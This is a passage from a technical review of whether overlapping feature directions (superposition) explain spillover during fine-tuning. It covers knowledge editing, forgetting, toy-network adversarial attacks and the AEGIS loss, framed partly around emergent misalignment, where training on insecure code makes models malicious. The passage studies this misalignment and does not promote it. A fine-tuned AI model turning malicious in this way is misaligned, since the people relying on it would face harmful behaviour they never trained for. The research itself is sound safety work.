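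The formula is exact only for very small steps, and the kernel can change during training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves as if the kernel were fixed, provided the prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly assumed a model stays close to its starting point, and shows that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can keep it there. The kernel may not need to stay fixed, however, if the relative influence of one training input on others stays roughly stable, as it did during language-model fine-tuning in work by Ren and Sutherland cited in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025). In that case, overlap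 measured before training should predict which behaviors move most, though perhaps not how far.

### Overlap between stored facts

Knowledge editing tests the reading factor fairly directly in real language models. An editor changes one fact, such as a person's native language, by adjusting a single weight matrix. The standard methods treat this matrix as a lookup table in which an activation vector (the key) retrieves another vector (the value). In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived that an edit for one key changes the value retrieved by another key by the intended change times a coefficient that measures the overlap between the two keys. The coefficient is 0 if the keys are perpendicular and 1 if the edit affects both facts equally. Hu and colleagues explain that models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits because these unwanted changes accumulate.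 One theory of why models lose skills in ordinary fine-tuning makes much the same argument.

They then measured the coefficient among 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most coefficients were close to zero, with a few large ones, and within a family the larger models generally had less overlap, which is roughly what crowding predicts.

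Crowding explains the large coefficients less well. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the coefficient for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit that makes French one man's native language also makes it the other's. They describe such pairs as closely related in content. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" are another such pair, with a coefficient of 1.00 in GPT-J. It seems at least as likely that the first layer responds to spelling, since both surnames end in "ovsky" and both product names in ".1". On either reading, the worst spillover in these models comes from something the two facts have in common. It still counts as superposition by this measure, because the coefficient measures only the overlap and not its cause.

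The editing method also affects what counts as overlap. To disturb existing facts as little as possible, it first whitens the keys, transforming them so that no direction is more common than any other. In the two Llama 3 models, most pairs of keys were nearly perpendicular after whitening but showed no such tendency in the raw activations. Plain gradient descent skips whitening and uses the raw product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning may spread along common directions more than these coefficients suggest.

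### The size of incidental overlap

The cosine between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages zero, and its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the features for insecure code and for contempt overlap only by chance, a push that raises one by 1 unit moves the other up or down by about 0.016 units, and moving the other by a full unit would take a push of about 64.

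Training probably moves many features, and a behavior probably depends on many, but the total push is still a single vector, and a linear readout of the behavior is a single direction. If the two are unrelated, their cosine is again about 1/64, so the many small overlaps don't add up to a large one. Incidental overlap can strongly affect a particular behavior only if the push is very large or the two directions happen to be unusually close. Among 100,000 random directions, the one that overlaps most with a given feature has a cosine of about 0.07.

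Across the network as a whole, however, most of the disturbance falls outside the target feature. If the push raises that feature by 1, the squared changes in the other 100,000 add up to about 24, compared with 1 for the target. But this disturbance is spread in tiny amounts over many features, and thresholds like the bias in the pentagon may remove much of it. The result looks more like diffuse damage than a coherent new personality.

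Nor can training remove much of the overlap. Shi and colleagues review a bound on the total: for $N$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least

$$\frac{N(N-m)}{m}.$$

For five features in two dimensions, this bound is 7.5. The regular pentagon meets it exactly, so no other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has less total overlap. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 23 per feature, only slightly below the 24 that random directions give. Training can do little to reduce the total, but it can determine which pairs overlap, for instance by giving opposite directions to features that never occur together.

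Some pairs of features can interfere much more than others. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. The directions for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and those for heads and tails point opposite ways along a line perpendicular to it. Pushing "rock" by 1 lowers the readings for "paper" and "scissors" by a half each and doesn't change those for "heads" and "tails". The paper proves that features in the standard toy model fall into separate groups like these when the network has used up its capacity. So even in a network with a lot of superposition, two particular features may not interfere at all.

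Measurements in real models agree with the $1/\sqrt{m}$ estimate, at least in the output layer. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each vocabulary token as a feature and compared the vectors that the final layer uses to score tokens. In four families of models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly proportional to $1/m$. The features behind a trait such as malice may be arranged differently from tokens. In the paper's toy networks, common features had small overlaps, close to the theoretical minimum, and rare features had larger ones. If large models are similar, incidental spillover should mostly affect rare features.

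The estimate also assumes that a network uses all its dimensions evenly. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384-dimensional representations and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6. Over the same range, attacks on the classifiers followed the overlaps between classes more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. If a language model's activations effectively occupied 100 dimensions instead of 4,096, a typical chance overlap would be 0.1, which would make spillover through incidental overlap much more plausible.

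### Interference weights

Overlap also creates unwanted connections between layers. Suppose one layer writes features into a crowded space and the next reads features out of it. Multiplying the two weight matrices gives an effective weight from every feature on one side to every feature on the other. Some of these weights are useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the ones that exist only because directions overlap "interference weights". These affect the output but do not help the network's performance, and often harm it slightly. In the pentagon, the useful weights connect each feature to itself, and the values 0.309 and −0.809 are interference weights.

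Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated between copies. With longer training, the interference weights became more regular but still did not match. This gives researchers a way to recognize interference weights, which should not recur in a separately trained network.

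Size is a less reliable way to tell interference weights from useful ones. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones. The informal note presents these results as preliminary, but links the overlap to an earlier finding in a small language model, where a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had both useful and interference weights in the same size range.

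In the note, Olah and colleagues also say it is quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least give them much less attention, because these weights are noise and serve no purpose in the model. They add that this conjecture "warrants serious scrutiny". But a connection that does nothing useful in the pretrained model could still affect one feature once fine-tuning strengthens the feature at its other end. If incidental overlap causes emergent misalignment, as the superposition account proposes, then interference weights matter for safety.

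### Overlap that follows meaning

The directions that training gives features depend partly on which features occur together, though the arithmetic so far treats the directions of unrelated features as random. Elhage and colleagues found that, roughly, features that tend to occur together in their toy networks get perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room, their directions are as close together as possible, and with even less, the network merges the features into one. Features that never occur together tend to get opposing directions.

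*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows why a network can benefit from placing related features close together. Its networks had to compress and recover a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. When "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be too, so a positive overlap between their vectors pushes the reading for "Christmas" in the right direction more often than not. Relying on such overlaps also lets the network use shorter vectors. If it filters out all interference, every word needs a vector of about length 1, and the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies fully on correlations, that total only has to equal the number of dimensions, which was 200 in the most compressed network. Clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and looser at 800, unless the researchers added weight decay.

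Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share them because they almost never come up together, which they call incidental interference. The days of the week might share them because the model has to represent how the days relate to one another, which they call structural interference. But insecure code and malice could fall between the two, as separate features that a network with more features than dimensions places close together because the same documents contain both.

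### What incidental overlap predicts

The derivations lead to five predictions about spillover. Some would also hold if two behaviors shared a single feature, so only the others can help distinguish the explanations.

| Prediction | Incidental overlap | Related features placed close together | One shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover grows with measured overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is about as strong in both directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
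| Its content is arbitrary | Yes | No | No |
| It differs between independently trained models | Yes | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| It shrinks when the network has more room | Yes | Yes | No |

The expression $a(w_i \cdot w_j)$ implies that training one feature moves another more when the two overlap more. Failing to find this pattern would damage the superposition explanation, but finding it would be much weaker evidence in favor. Two behaviors that use the same feature will also have similar directions, so a high cosine between misalignment directions in a fine-tuned model is not enough to identify the source of the similarity. A test also has to measure overlap in the right place, because the weight-level formula has both a reading factor and a writing factor.

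The effect is symmetric because $w_i \cdot w_j$ and $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ are the same in either order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* proves a version of this for a single training step. If a step that makes answer A more likely also raises the log-probability of answer B by some amount, then an equal step on B raises that of A by the same amount. The proof makes no assumption about why the two are linked, so a shared feature also predicts symmetry. Under either explanation, real fine-tuning can be asymmetric. Thresholds may filter out a leak in one direction but not the other, and Adam, the optimizer most developers use, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A strong asymmetry would be more evidence against this simple linear picture than evidence for any rival.

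Changes in unrelated traits better distinguish superposition from other explanations. Chance overlaps between features are as likely to be negative as positive, so training on insecure code should weaken as many unrelated traits as it strengthens. Researchers who test only for harmful answers would miss most of these changes, so a fair test needs a broad set of behaviors, most of them unrelated to harm.

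Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to represent seven features in two dimensions, starting from different random points. When the features were independent, the angles between them varied freely from one network to the next, and only 5% of attacks designed for one network worked on another. When the features occurred together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks settled into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. Separately trained image classifiers also had similar overlap patterns, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and they placed "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. If language models behave like this, much of the overlap between their features depends on the structure of the data rather than on the random starting point.

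For language models, the comparison must be between models that were pretrained separately. Pretraining sets most of the feature directions, so two fine-tuning runs that start from the same model inherit the same chance overlaps and should show similar spillover. Agreement between such runs is therefore not evidence against incidental overlap. If models from different developers, with different random starting points, all turn malicious after training on insecure code, chance is a much less likely explanation. But these models learned from similar text, so related features could lie close together in all of them.

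More dimensions should reduce spillover from any kind of overlap between distinct features, but would not remove spillover from a single shared feature. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts once their small networks had a dimension for every feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the directions of twelve features with cyclic correlations formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions and became perpendicular in twelve. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in two very large models. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction, because a larger model may also represent more features and so be no less crowded. A clean test would change the width and keep the features fixed, which is feasible in small networks where the experimenter chooses the features.

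## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Researchers who build a small network and its training data can choose the features, so they can calculate how much any two feature directions overlap and change that overlap on purpose. In a language model, they first have to estimate what the features are. Most of these small-network experiments measure forgetting, vulnerability to attack or the spread of new knowledge. They don't reproduce anything like emergent misalignment, so they are better evidence of whether overlap can make a change to one feature affect another than of how often this happens in fine-tuning.

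### Overlap and forgetting

A network that learns one task after another often gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is a kind of spillover, because the new training data do not target the old skills. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied forgetting in networks with made-up features. In one set-up, each input begins as a list of 50 feature strengths, most of them zero. A fixed random network turns this list into 2,000 numbers, and another fixed network assigns the input to one of 25 classes. The trainable network receives only the 2,000 numbers, which it must compress into nine before predicting the class.

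Each task had its own set of features. During later tasks, the researchers also replayed some stored examples from earlier ones, a common way to limit forgetting. To measure a feature, they activated it on its own and recorded the vector $w_i$ that appeared in the nine-number layer. The length $R_i$ of this vector is the feature's strength, and its overlap with the other features is

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{w_i}{R_i} \cdot w_j\right)^2.$$

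When $R_i$ falls, the network is forgetting feature $i$. Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation that uses the current value of $R_i$, the overlap $S_i$ and the time since the feature first appeared to predict how fast $R_i$ changes.

Features lost strength fastest when they were weak and overlapped heavily with others, especially soon after the network first learned them. Among strong features, more overlap made little difference and sometimes went with slightly better retention, so overlap alone did not predict forgetting. Sparser features overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, so networks with more superposition did not always forget more.

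A measure of capacity in Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, helps explain why strength matters. It gives the share of a direction that a feature has to itself, and in the notation above it equals

$$C_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2 + S_i}.$$

With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 2 has a share of 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.5 has a share of 0.2. The weak feature's reading is mostly interference even before new training begins, so a small disturbance can harm it more.

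The evidence from Wasilewski and colleagues has some weaknesses. They measured feature strength rather than accuracy on the old tasks, and a feature can weaken without the network making more mistakes. The coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, although the main effects kept the same direction. The experiment also changed overlap by changing sparsity, which also affects feature strength.

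Masip and colleagues also analyzed a simpler network, in which each feature has its own trainable vector and a linear readout combines them into a prediction. If a new task uses none of the old task's features, the old vectors do not move, no matter how much they overlap with the new ones. This follows from the reading factor in the weight-update formula, because the old features are absent from the new inputs. Overlap between directions in a crowded layer therefore causes forgetting only if the two tasks also overlap in what the trained weights receive as input.

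The same analysis predicts the most forgetting when old features stay active during the new task but no longer help with it, or help in the opposite direction. Masip and colleagues tested part of this prediction on five tasks in a row. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but each task depended on only some of them. The old features then became shorter and turned toward other features. More readouts made this worse because they left fewer directions unused.

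Adding layers before the feature vectors also increased forgetting, and some forgetting then occurred even between tasks with no features in common. This may be why the deeper network in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* forgets even though its tasks have separate features. That network's inputs also mix all the features into one signal, so the first layer can receive similar inputs from two tasks even when their features are different.

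Forgetting can also happen with little change in overlap. Masip and colleagues trained a small image classifier on five pairs of object classes in turn and tracked its features with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several versions of a model at once. Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell while overlap stayed largely stable. The main change was that the old features' vectors became shorter. When the researchers rebuilt the old readouts to match the features' new directions, accuracy recovered fully only for the first pair. They call these results preliminary. A version of the experiment without separate readouts for each pair showed more overlap.

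### Adversarial attacks as a test of interference

Experiments on adversarial examples provide cleaner evidence that overlap itself can change a network's output. Stevinson and colleagues gave small networks evidence for $k$ classes, made them compress it into $m$ numbers, and trained them to pick the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be calculated from the input, so the researchers could recompute it after every change. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

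For a linear network of this kind, they derived the most efficient way to move an input from class $j$ toward class $k$. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the network reads for the two classes, the best change to the input is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Each part of the input therefore changes according to how much its direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, so evidence for a class unrelated to $j$ or $k$ also changes if its direction overlaps with this difference. The attacks from a standard search closely matched this prediction. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero with it.

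Attacks failed once the networks had a dimension for every class, because any input change large enough to alter the network's answer then also changed the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack steadily fell. In another control, they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, while the other directions still overlapped. Attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. This control is especially informative because it removes one feature's overlap without adding dimensions.

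The pattern partly holds in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognize ten kinds of object and narrowed the layer before its final readout. An attack that made it mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 for ten dimensions. The narrowest classifier was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 59% compared with 89%. Overlap also increased as the layer narrowed in a different architecture, whose accuracy depended less on the layer's width.

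These results support the mechanism but do not show that it drives spillover from fine-tuning. An attacker can choose the sign of every part of a change to do the most damage, so many small overlaps add up. Training on insecure code does not select changes for their effect on unrelated behavior, so chance overlaps with that behavior would partly cancel. An attack also leaves the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning can adjust later layers to compensate for interference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable to attack.

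### Updates that spread and updates that do not

Changes can also spread because several pieces of knowledge depend on the same structure. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 made-up entities arranged in rings, such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. The network's representations took on the shape of the rings. Editing a single fact also distorted the representations of other entities, and did so more when the edit moved an entity further around its ring. Edits involving the days of the week had a similar effect in Llama and Mamba language models. This is hard to attribute to incidental overlap, because the affected entities all belong to the structure that the edit contradicts.

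However, an update does not always affect everything that depends on a shared structure. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks received only identification numbers for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, and never the cities' coordinates. A network that learned all seven tasks arranged the cities internally in something close to a world map.

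Park then invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and fine-tuned the network on them using one task at a time. If all seven tasks used the same map, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped with the other six. Fine-tuning on angles helped with all six, but fine-tuning on distances helped with none, although the network could answer distance questions about the new cities.

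Park trained separate networks on one task each and compared how they arranged the cities. When two tasks produced more similar arrangements, more of what the fine-tuned network learned about Atlantis tended to spread between those tasks. This is puzzling because the fine-tuned network had learned all the tasks together and seemed to use one map for them.

Distance training could also undo the benefit of another task. When Park fine-tuned a network on distance and another task together, it generally did worse on the remaining tasks than a network fine-tuned on only the better of the two. A linear readout of location, trained on the ordinary cities, had nearly ten times as much error on the Atlantis cities after fine-tuning that included distance as after fine-tuning without it. Park interprets this to mean that distance training stored the new cities in directions that the other tasks do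 not use.

Lack of space does not seem to explain this failure. A network that had seen Atlantis from the start of pretraining placed its cities as accurately as any others, and doubling the network's width did not fix the problem with distance. Park's results are correlational, but they suggest that a shared representation produces spillover only if fine-tuning changes it rather than building something separate beside it. Anyone who explains emergent misalignment by a shared feature for malice must therefore also explain why training on insecure code changes that feature.

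Updates also spread unevenly between tasks. Tasks that passed on a lot often gained little from fine-tuning on other tasks, though the pattern was noisy. The similarity of two arrangements cannot explain this, because it is the same in either order. The unevenness is at most weak evidence against the symmetry that the overlap formula predicts, because that prediction applies to one small training step, while Park trained for 30 passes through the data and scored each task on its own scale.

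### The effect of the pretraining run

How far fine-tuning generalizes can depend heavily on chance in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 networks on the city tasks, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then taught each network a new task, the signed angle between two lines that connect four cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups.

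Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 networks showed no clear generalization. Most of them still did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on. Reordering the fine-tuning data usually changed the result much less than starting from a different pretrained network.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the networks' internal representations. In a separate version of the set-up, adding each city's true coordinates to the activations raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while adding coordinates shuffled between cities left it at 17%. They also trained two poor networks to match the activations of a good one, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match its outputs instead had no such effect.

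The same intervention worked in small language models. Yang and Park took ten versions of Pythia-160M, an open model, each pretrained from a different random starting point, and fine-tuned the weakest on facts about invented people and places. It then correctly answered 22% of questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy rose to 40% when they also made its activations in a late layer match those of a stronger version. When they instead kept those activations close to their original values, accuracy was 26%.

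Incidental overlap predicts that spillover will differ between separately pretrained models, but such variation is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. In these results, the models varied in how they formed a map of the world that many tasks could use, and Yang and Park did not measure overlap between unrelated features. If emergent misalignment also varied between pretraining runs, the cause could equally be differences in how well the runs had formed a shared feature.

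The study also found that fine-tuning can change a representation more than the task requires. Networks that generalized well tended to change their weights least. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the activations in one layer, networks with good representations could still learn the new task, but those with poor representations often could not learn even the training version. Without the penalty, the networks with poor representations apparently fitted the examples by changing what they had learned before. Such changes could disturb other behavior even in a network with enough room to represent its features without superposition.

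### Networks that look crowded before training is complete

A network that hasn't trained for long enough can appear to have superposition even when it has enough capacity to represent every feature separately. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough to give every feature a perpendicular direction. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features looked superposed when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% did when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network needs more steps to separate it from the others.

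An experiment that compares spillover in narrow and wide networks has to train both long enough. Otherwise the wide network may still have overlap that more training would remove, and the benefit of width will look smaller than it is. Something similar could happen in language models, where many features are rare. Two rare features might overlap because the model has seen too few examples to separate them, even if it has room to. That would not be superposition in the strict sense, but changing one feature during fine-tuning could still change the other.

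The choice of measure can mislead as well. Bal scores each feature by

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. As written, however, the score also depends on length. A perpendicular feature with a squared length of 1.25 scores 0.8, which falls in Bal's range for superposed features although it overlaps with nothing. A feature with almost no length can score 1. Bal therefore checks lengths separately, which mattered in a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions. Every feature scored about 0.08, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped it, but the average squared length was 1.40. The capacity measure $C_i$ avoids this problem, because it is 1 for a perpendicular feature of any length and close to 0 for a tiny feature that overlaps with larger ones.

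### Limits of small networks as models of language models

Toy networks probably exaggerate chance overlap between features. By the $1/\sqrt{m}$ estimate, a typical overlap is 0.33 in the nine-number layer of the forgetting study and 0.016 in Llama 3 8B, so a push along one feature moves an unrelated one about twenty times as much in the small network. An effect easily seen there could be negligible in a language model, unless the model uses far fewer dimensions than it has.

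Many toy networks also have features that occur independently, unlike words or topics in real text. In the word-recovery networks of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the word "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it appeared alone. In 81% of the test passages that contained it, overlap with the other words present improved its recovery. Such a network depends on some of its interference, so removing all overlap could reduce spillover but also remove useful information.

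Extra width separates some related features faster than others. As the word-recovery networks became wider, the features for the names of the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A wider language model might therefore have less spillover between some pairs of behaviors and about as much as before between others. Experiments on toy networks cannot show which group insecure code and malice belong to, or whether they are separate features at all, because the experimenter makes that choice.

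## Lost skills after ordinary fine-tuning of language models

Catastrophic forgetting is also the most common kind of spillover in language models, and it can happen without harmful training data. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on example answers lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. The loss depends heavily on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) compared two runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The run with a lower learning rate and fewer examples per step scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old skills.

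Overlap between features can contribute to forgetting in small networks, but for language models the argument has to rely on theory and indirect measurements. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a detailed theory that attributes the lost skills to superposition.

### How narrow data could merge features

According to the theory, pretraining text covers so many subjects that any two given features are rarely active together. The main problem with overlapping feature directions is then that inactive features can be misread as active, and training limits these errors by making the directions nearly perpendicular.

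A narrow dataset changes which features occur together. Suppose a model has one feature for numerals and another for worked solutions, and a developer fine-tunes it on math problems. Both features are now active in almost every example, so any overlap between their directions distorts the readings of both. Training can remove the distortion by making the two directions exactly perpendicular or by merging them into one. Merging barely hurts performance on the math data, because the features always appear together there, and it frees a dimension for other features. Chen and colleagues argue that a network with too few dimensions will therefore merge them, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did with correlated features.

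The harm appears on other text. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the original directions of the two features, perpendicular and of length 1, and let the merged direction be $u = (w_a + w_b)/\sqrt{2}$. If a news story contains a numeral but no worked solution, the layer now represents it as

$$(w_a \cdot u)\,u = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_a + w_b).$$

The reading for numerals has fallen from 1 to ½, and the reading for worked solutions has risen from 0 to ½.

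This error passes through the later layers and shifts the final activation vector $h$ by some amount $\delta$. The model gives each token $j$ in its vocabulary a score $v_j \cdot h + b_j$ and predicts the token with the highest score. The scores divide the activation space into regions with flat boundaries, one region per token. If the correct token is $y$, the shift reduces its lead over a rival token $k$ by

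$$(v_k - v_y)\cdot \delta.$$

When the reduction is larger than the correct token's lead, the activations cross a decision boundary and the model predicts the wrong token. The activations shift mostly along the directions of the merged features, so under this theory errors should favor tokens related to the fine-tuning task.

In this theory, fine-tuning creates the overlap between features that its data bring together, whereas in the derivations for a fixed set of directions, the overlap existed before fine-tuning. Extra width should still help, because a network with spare dimensions has room to keep the features perpendicular. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, but they compared the sizes on time and memory, not on lost skills.

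### Assumptions behind the theory

To get from weights to features, Chen and colleagues assume an idealized one-to-one link between rows and features. Each row of a real weight matrix responds to several features, so they replace the matrix with a virtual one that has one row per feature, pointing in that feature's direction. Two features are then perpendicular whenever their rows are, and adding part of row $b$ to row $a$ turns feature $a$ toward feature $b$.

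They prove that such a virtual matrix exists for any layer approximated as linear, but the proof is too general to explain much about fine-tuning. The virtual rows depend only on the list of feature directions and some arbitrary scale factors. Everything specific to the layer is in a second matrix, which writes the results back into the residual stream. One can therefore describe any change to the layer as a change in the second matrix alone, without changing any feature direction. The construction simplifies the algebra, but it can't show that a training step on the real weights merges features.

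The argument for merging also relies on the loss function of toy networks trained to reconstruct their features. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so interference that leaves the prediction unchanged may increase its loss very little. The pressure to merge could then be weak, especially in a short fine-tuning run.

Even the account of pretraining needs some correction. Chen and colleagues say that inputs with a single active feature carry most of the weight in the loss. If there are $N$ features and each is active with a small probability $p$, inputs with two active features carry about $Np/2$ times as much weight as inputs with one. The claim therefore fails once the average token has more than two active features, as it almost certainly does in language models. The weaker claim that any particular pair of features rarely occurs together still holds, and it may be enough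 for the theory.

### The AEGIS loss and its results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 14 tasks, including grade-school math, code generation and eight language-understanding tasks. They measured general ability by average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks. Their standard fine-tuning baseline pairs every task example with a general one, which already guards against forgetting. The general set had 12,110 examples for Mistral and 31,931 for Qwen.

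Chen and colleagues' method, AEGIS, adds a penalty on the general examples. Before training, it records how far the correct token leads each alternative in the original model. During training, it penalizes changes in these leads beyond a tolerance, as well as any lead that becomes negative. The tolerance is wider for alternatives that were plausible under the original model, and the penalty does not apply to an increase that all the leads share. Ordinary training rewards only the correct token at each position, whereas AEGIS also constrains drift toward every other token. Chen and colleagues expect this to protect more features with fewer examples.

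General accuracy was higher with AEGIS than with standard fine-tuning in all 42 combinations of model and task, by an average of 1.9 points. AEGIS also beat six other methods in 38 of the combinations, but its average lead over the best of them was only 0.8 points. Performance on the fine-tuning task usually rose too, for example from 37.5% to 41.8% for Mistral and from 75.5% to 80.1% for Gemma on the math problems.

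Chen and colleagues report no error bars, only that the variance across five runs stayed below 0.03, so a gain of a point or two in one combination means little. Gains in all 42 combinations are harder to attribute to chance. The results omit the untuned models' accuracy on the 44 benchmarks, so they show that AEGIS loses less accuracy than standard fine-tuning, but not how much either one loses.

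The method needs about 1.27 times as much computation as standard fine-tuning. It took 1.31 times as much total processor time for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and roughly twice as much for the 3-billion-parameter one.

The tokens that the errors favored are more informative about the theory. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, answering "yes" or "no". On unrelated text, the model then often scored "yes" or "no" above the end-of-text marker when that marker was correct. The four most common changes of this kind accounted for 10,457 new ranking errors. After training on code, many of the new errors favored digits. With AEGIS, the most common errors mostly involved punctuation and small words such as "and", as they did in the original model.

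In Qwen2.5-7B, AEGIS had 26 to 35% fewer new crossings, in which a competing token overtakes the correct one, than the average of the other methods. But this count does not track general accuracy closely. DARE, a method that discards most of the weight changes, had slightly more new crossings than standard fine-tuning after training on CodeAlpaca (1.98 million against 1.94 million), yet its general accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The totals are also hard to reconcile. For the math task, the original 18.6 million crossings plus the new ones minus the recovered ones come to about 15.1 million, but the reported total is 4.4 million. The counts cover only the top half of the competing tokens, which may explain the difference if that half varied between models.

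### Limiting drift without a theory of features

AEGIS works on token scores and does not identify features or measure their overlap, unlike methods that block chosen features inside the model. It could therefore reduce lost skills whatever causes the drift. The theory also implies that other limits on drift should work. Chen and colleagues prove that predictions cannot flip if the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, stays small enough.

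*TMS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning superposition. For any test scored between 0 and 1, fine-tuning changes the expected score by at most the average over prompts of

$$\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two models' answers to a prompt. The bound is loose. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt still allows a change of 20 points. But it holds for any cause of drift, so the success of a method that limits drift cannot by itself reveal the cause.

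Experiments disagree about how well drift predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicted forgetting, whatever the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence accompanied more forgetting on one dataset but often less on another, though each correlation used only six runs. The kind of drift may therefore matter as well as the amount. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that training on example answers disrupted more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did, which might help explain why it also caused more forgetting.

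Chen and colleagues' comparisons give some support to constraining every token separately. PSFT, which they chose to represent limits on KL divergence, improved general accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points over standard fine-tuning. They explain that a KL penalty on the task data conflicts with learning the task, because the model can't fully adopt the new answer while staying close to its old one.

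A penalty on general data, which AEGIS uses, would avoid most of that conflict. The fairest comparison for AEGIS would be a plain KL penalty on the same general examples. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests that such a penalty could do well. Combining a KL penalty with replay of data meant to resemble the original training data almost eliminated forgetting, with a mild loss in learning the new task. A fair comparison would also tune the learning rate for each method. Chen and colleagues used one rate throughout, but Joshi and colleagues found that methods can compare very differently once researchers tune each one for both new and old skills.

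The gains are therefore weak evidence for the theory. A more direct test would measure whether the directions of features that occur together in the fine-tuning data move closer together, and whether the skills that depend on distinguishing those features decline most.

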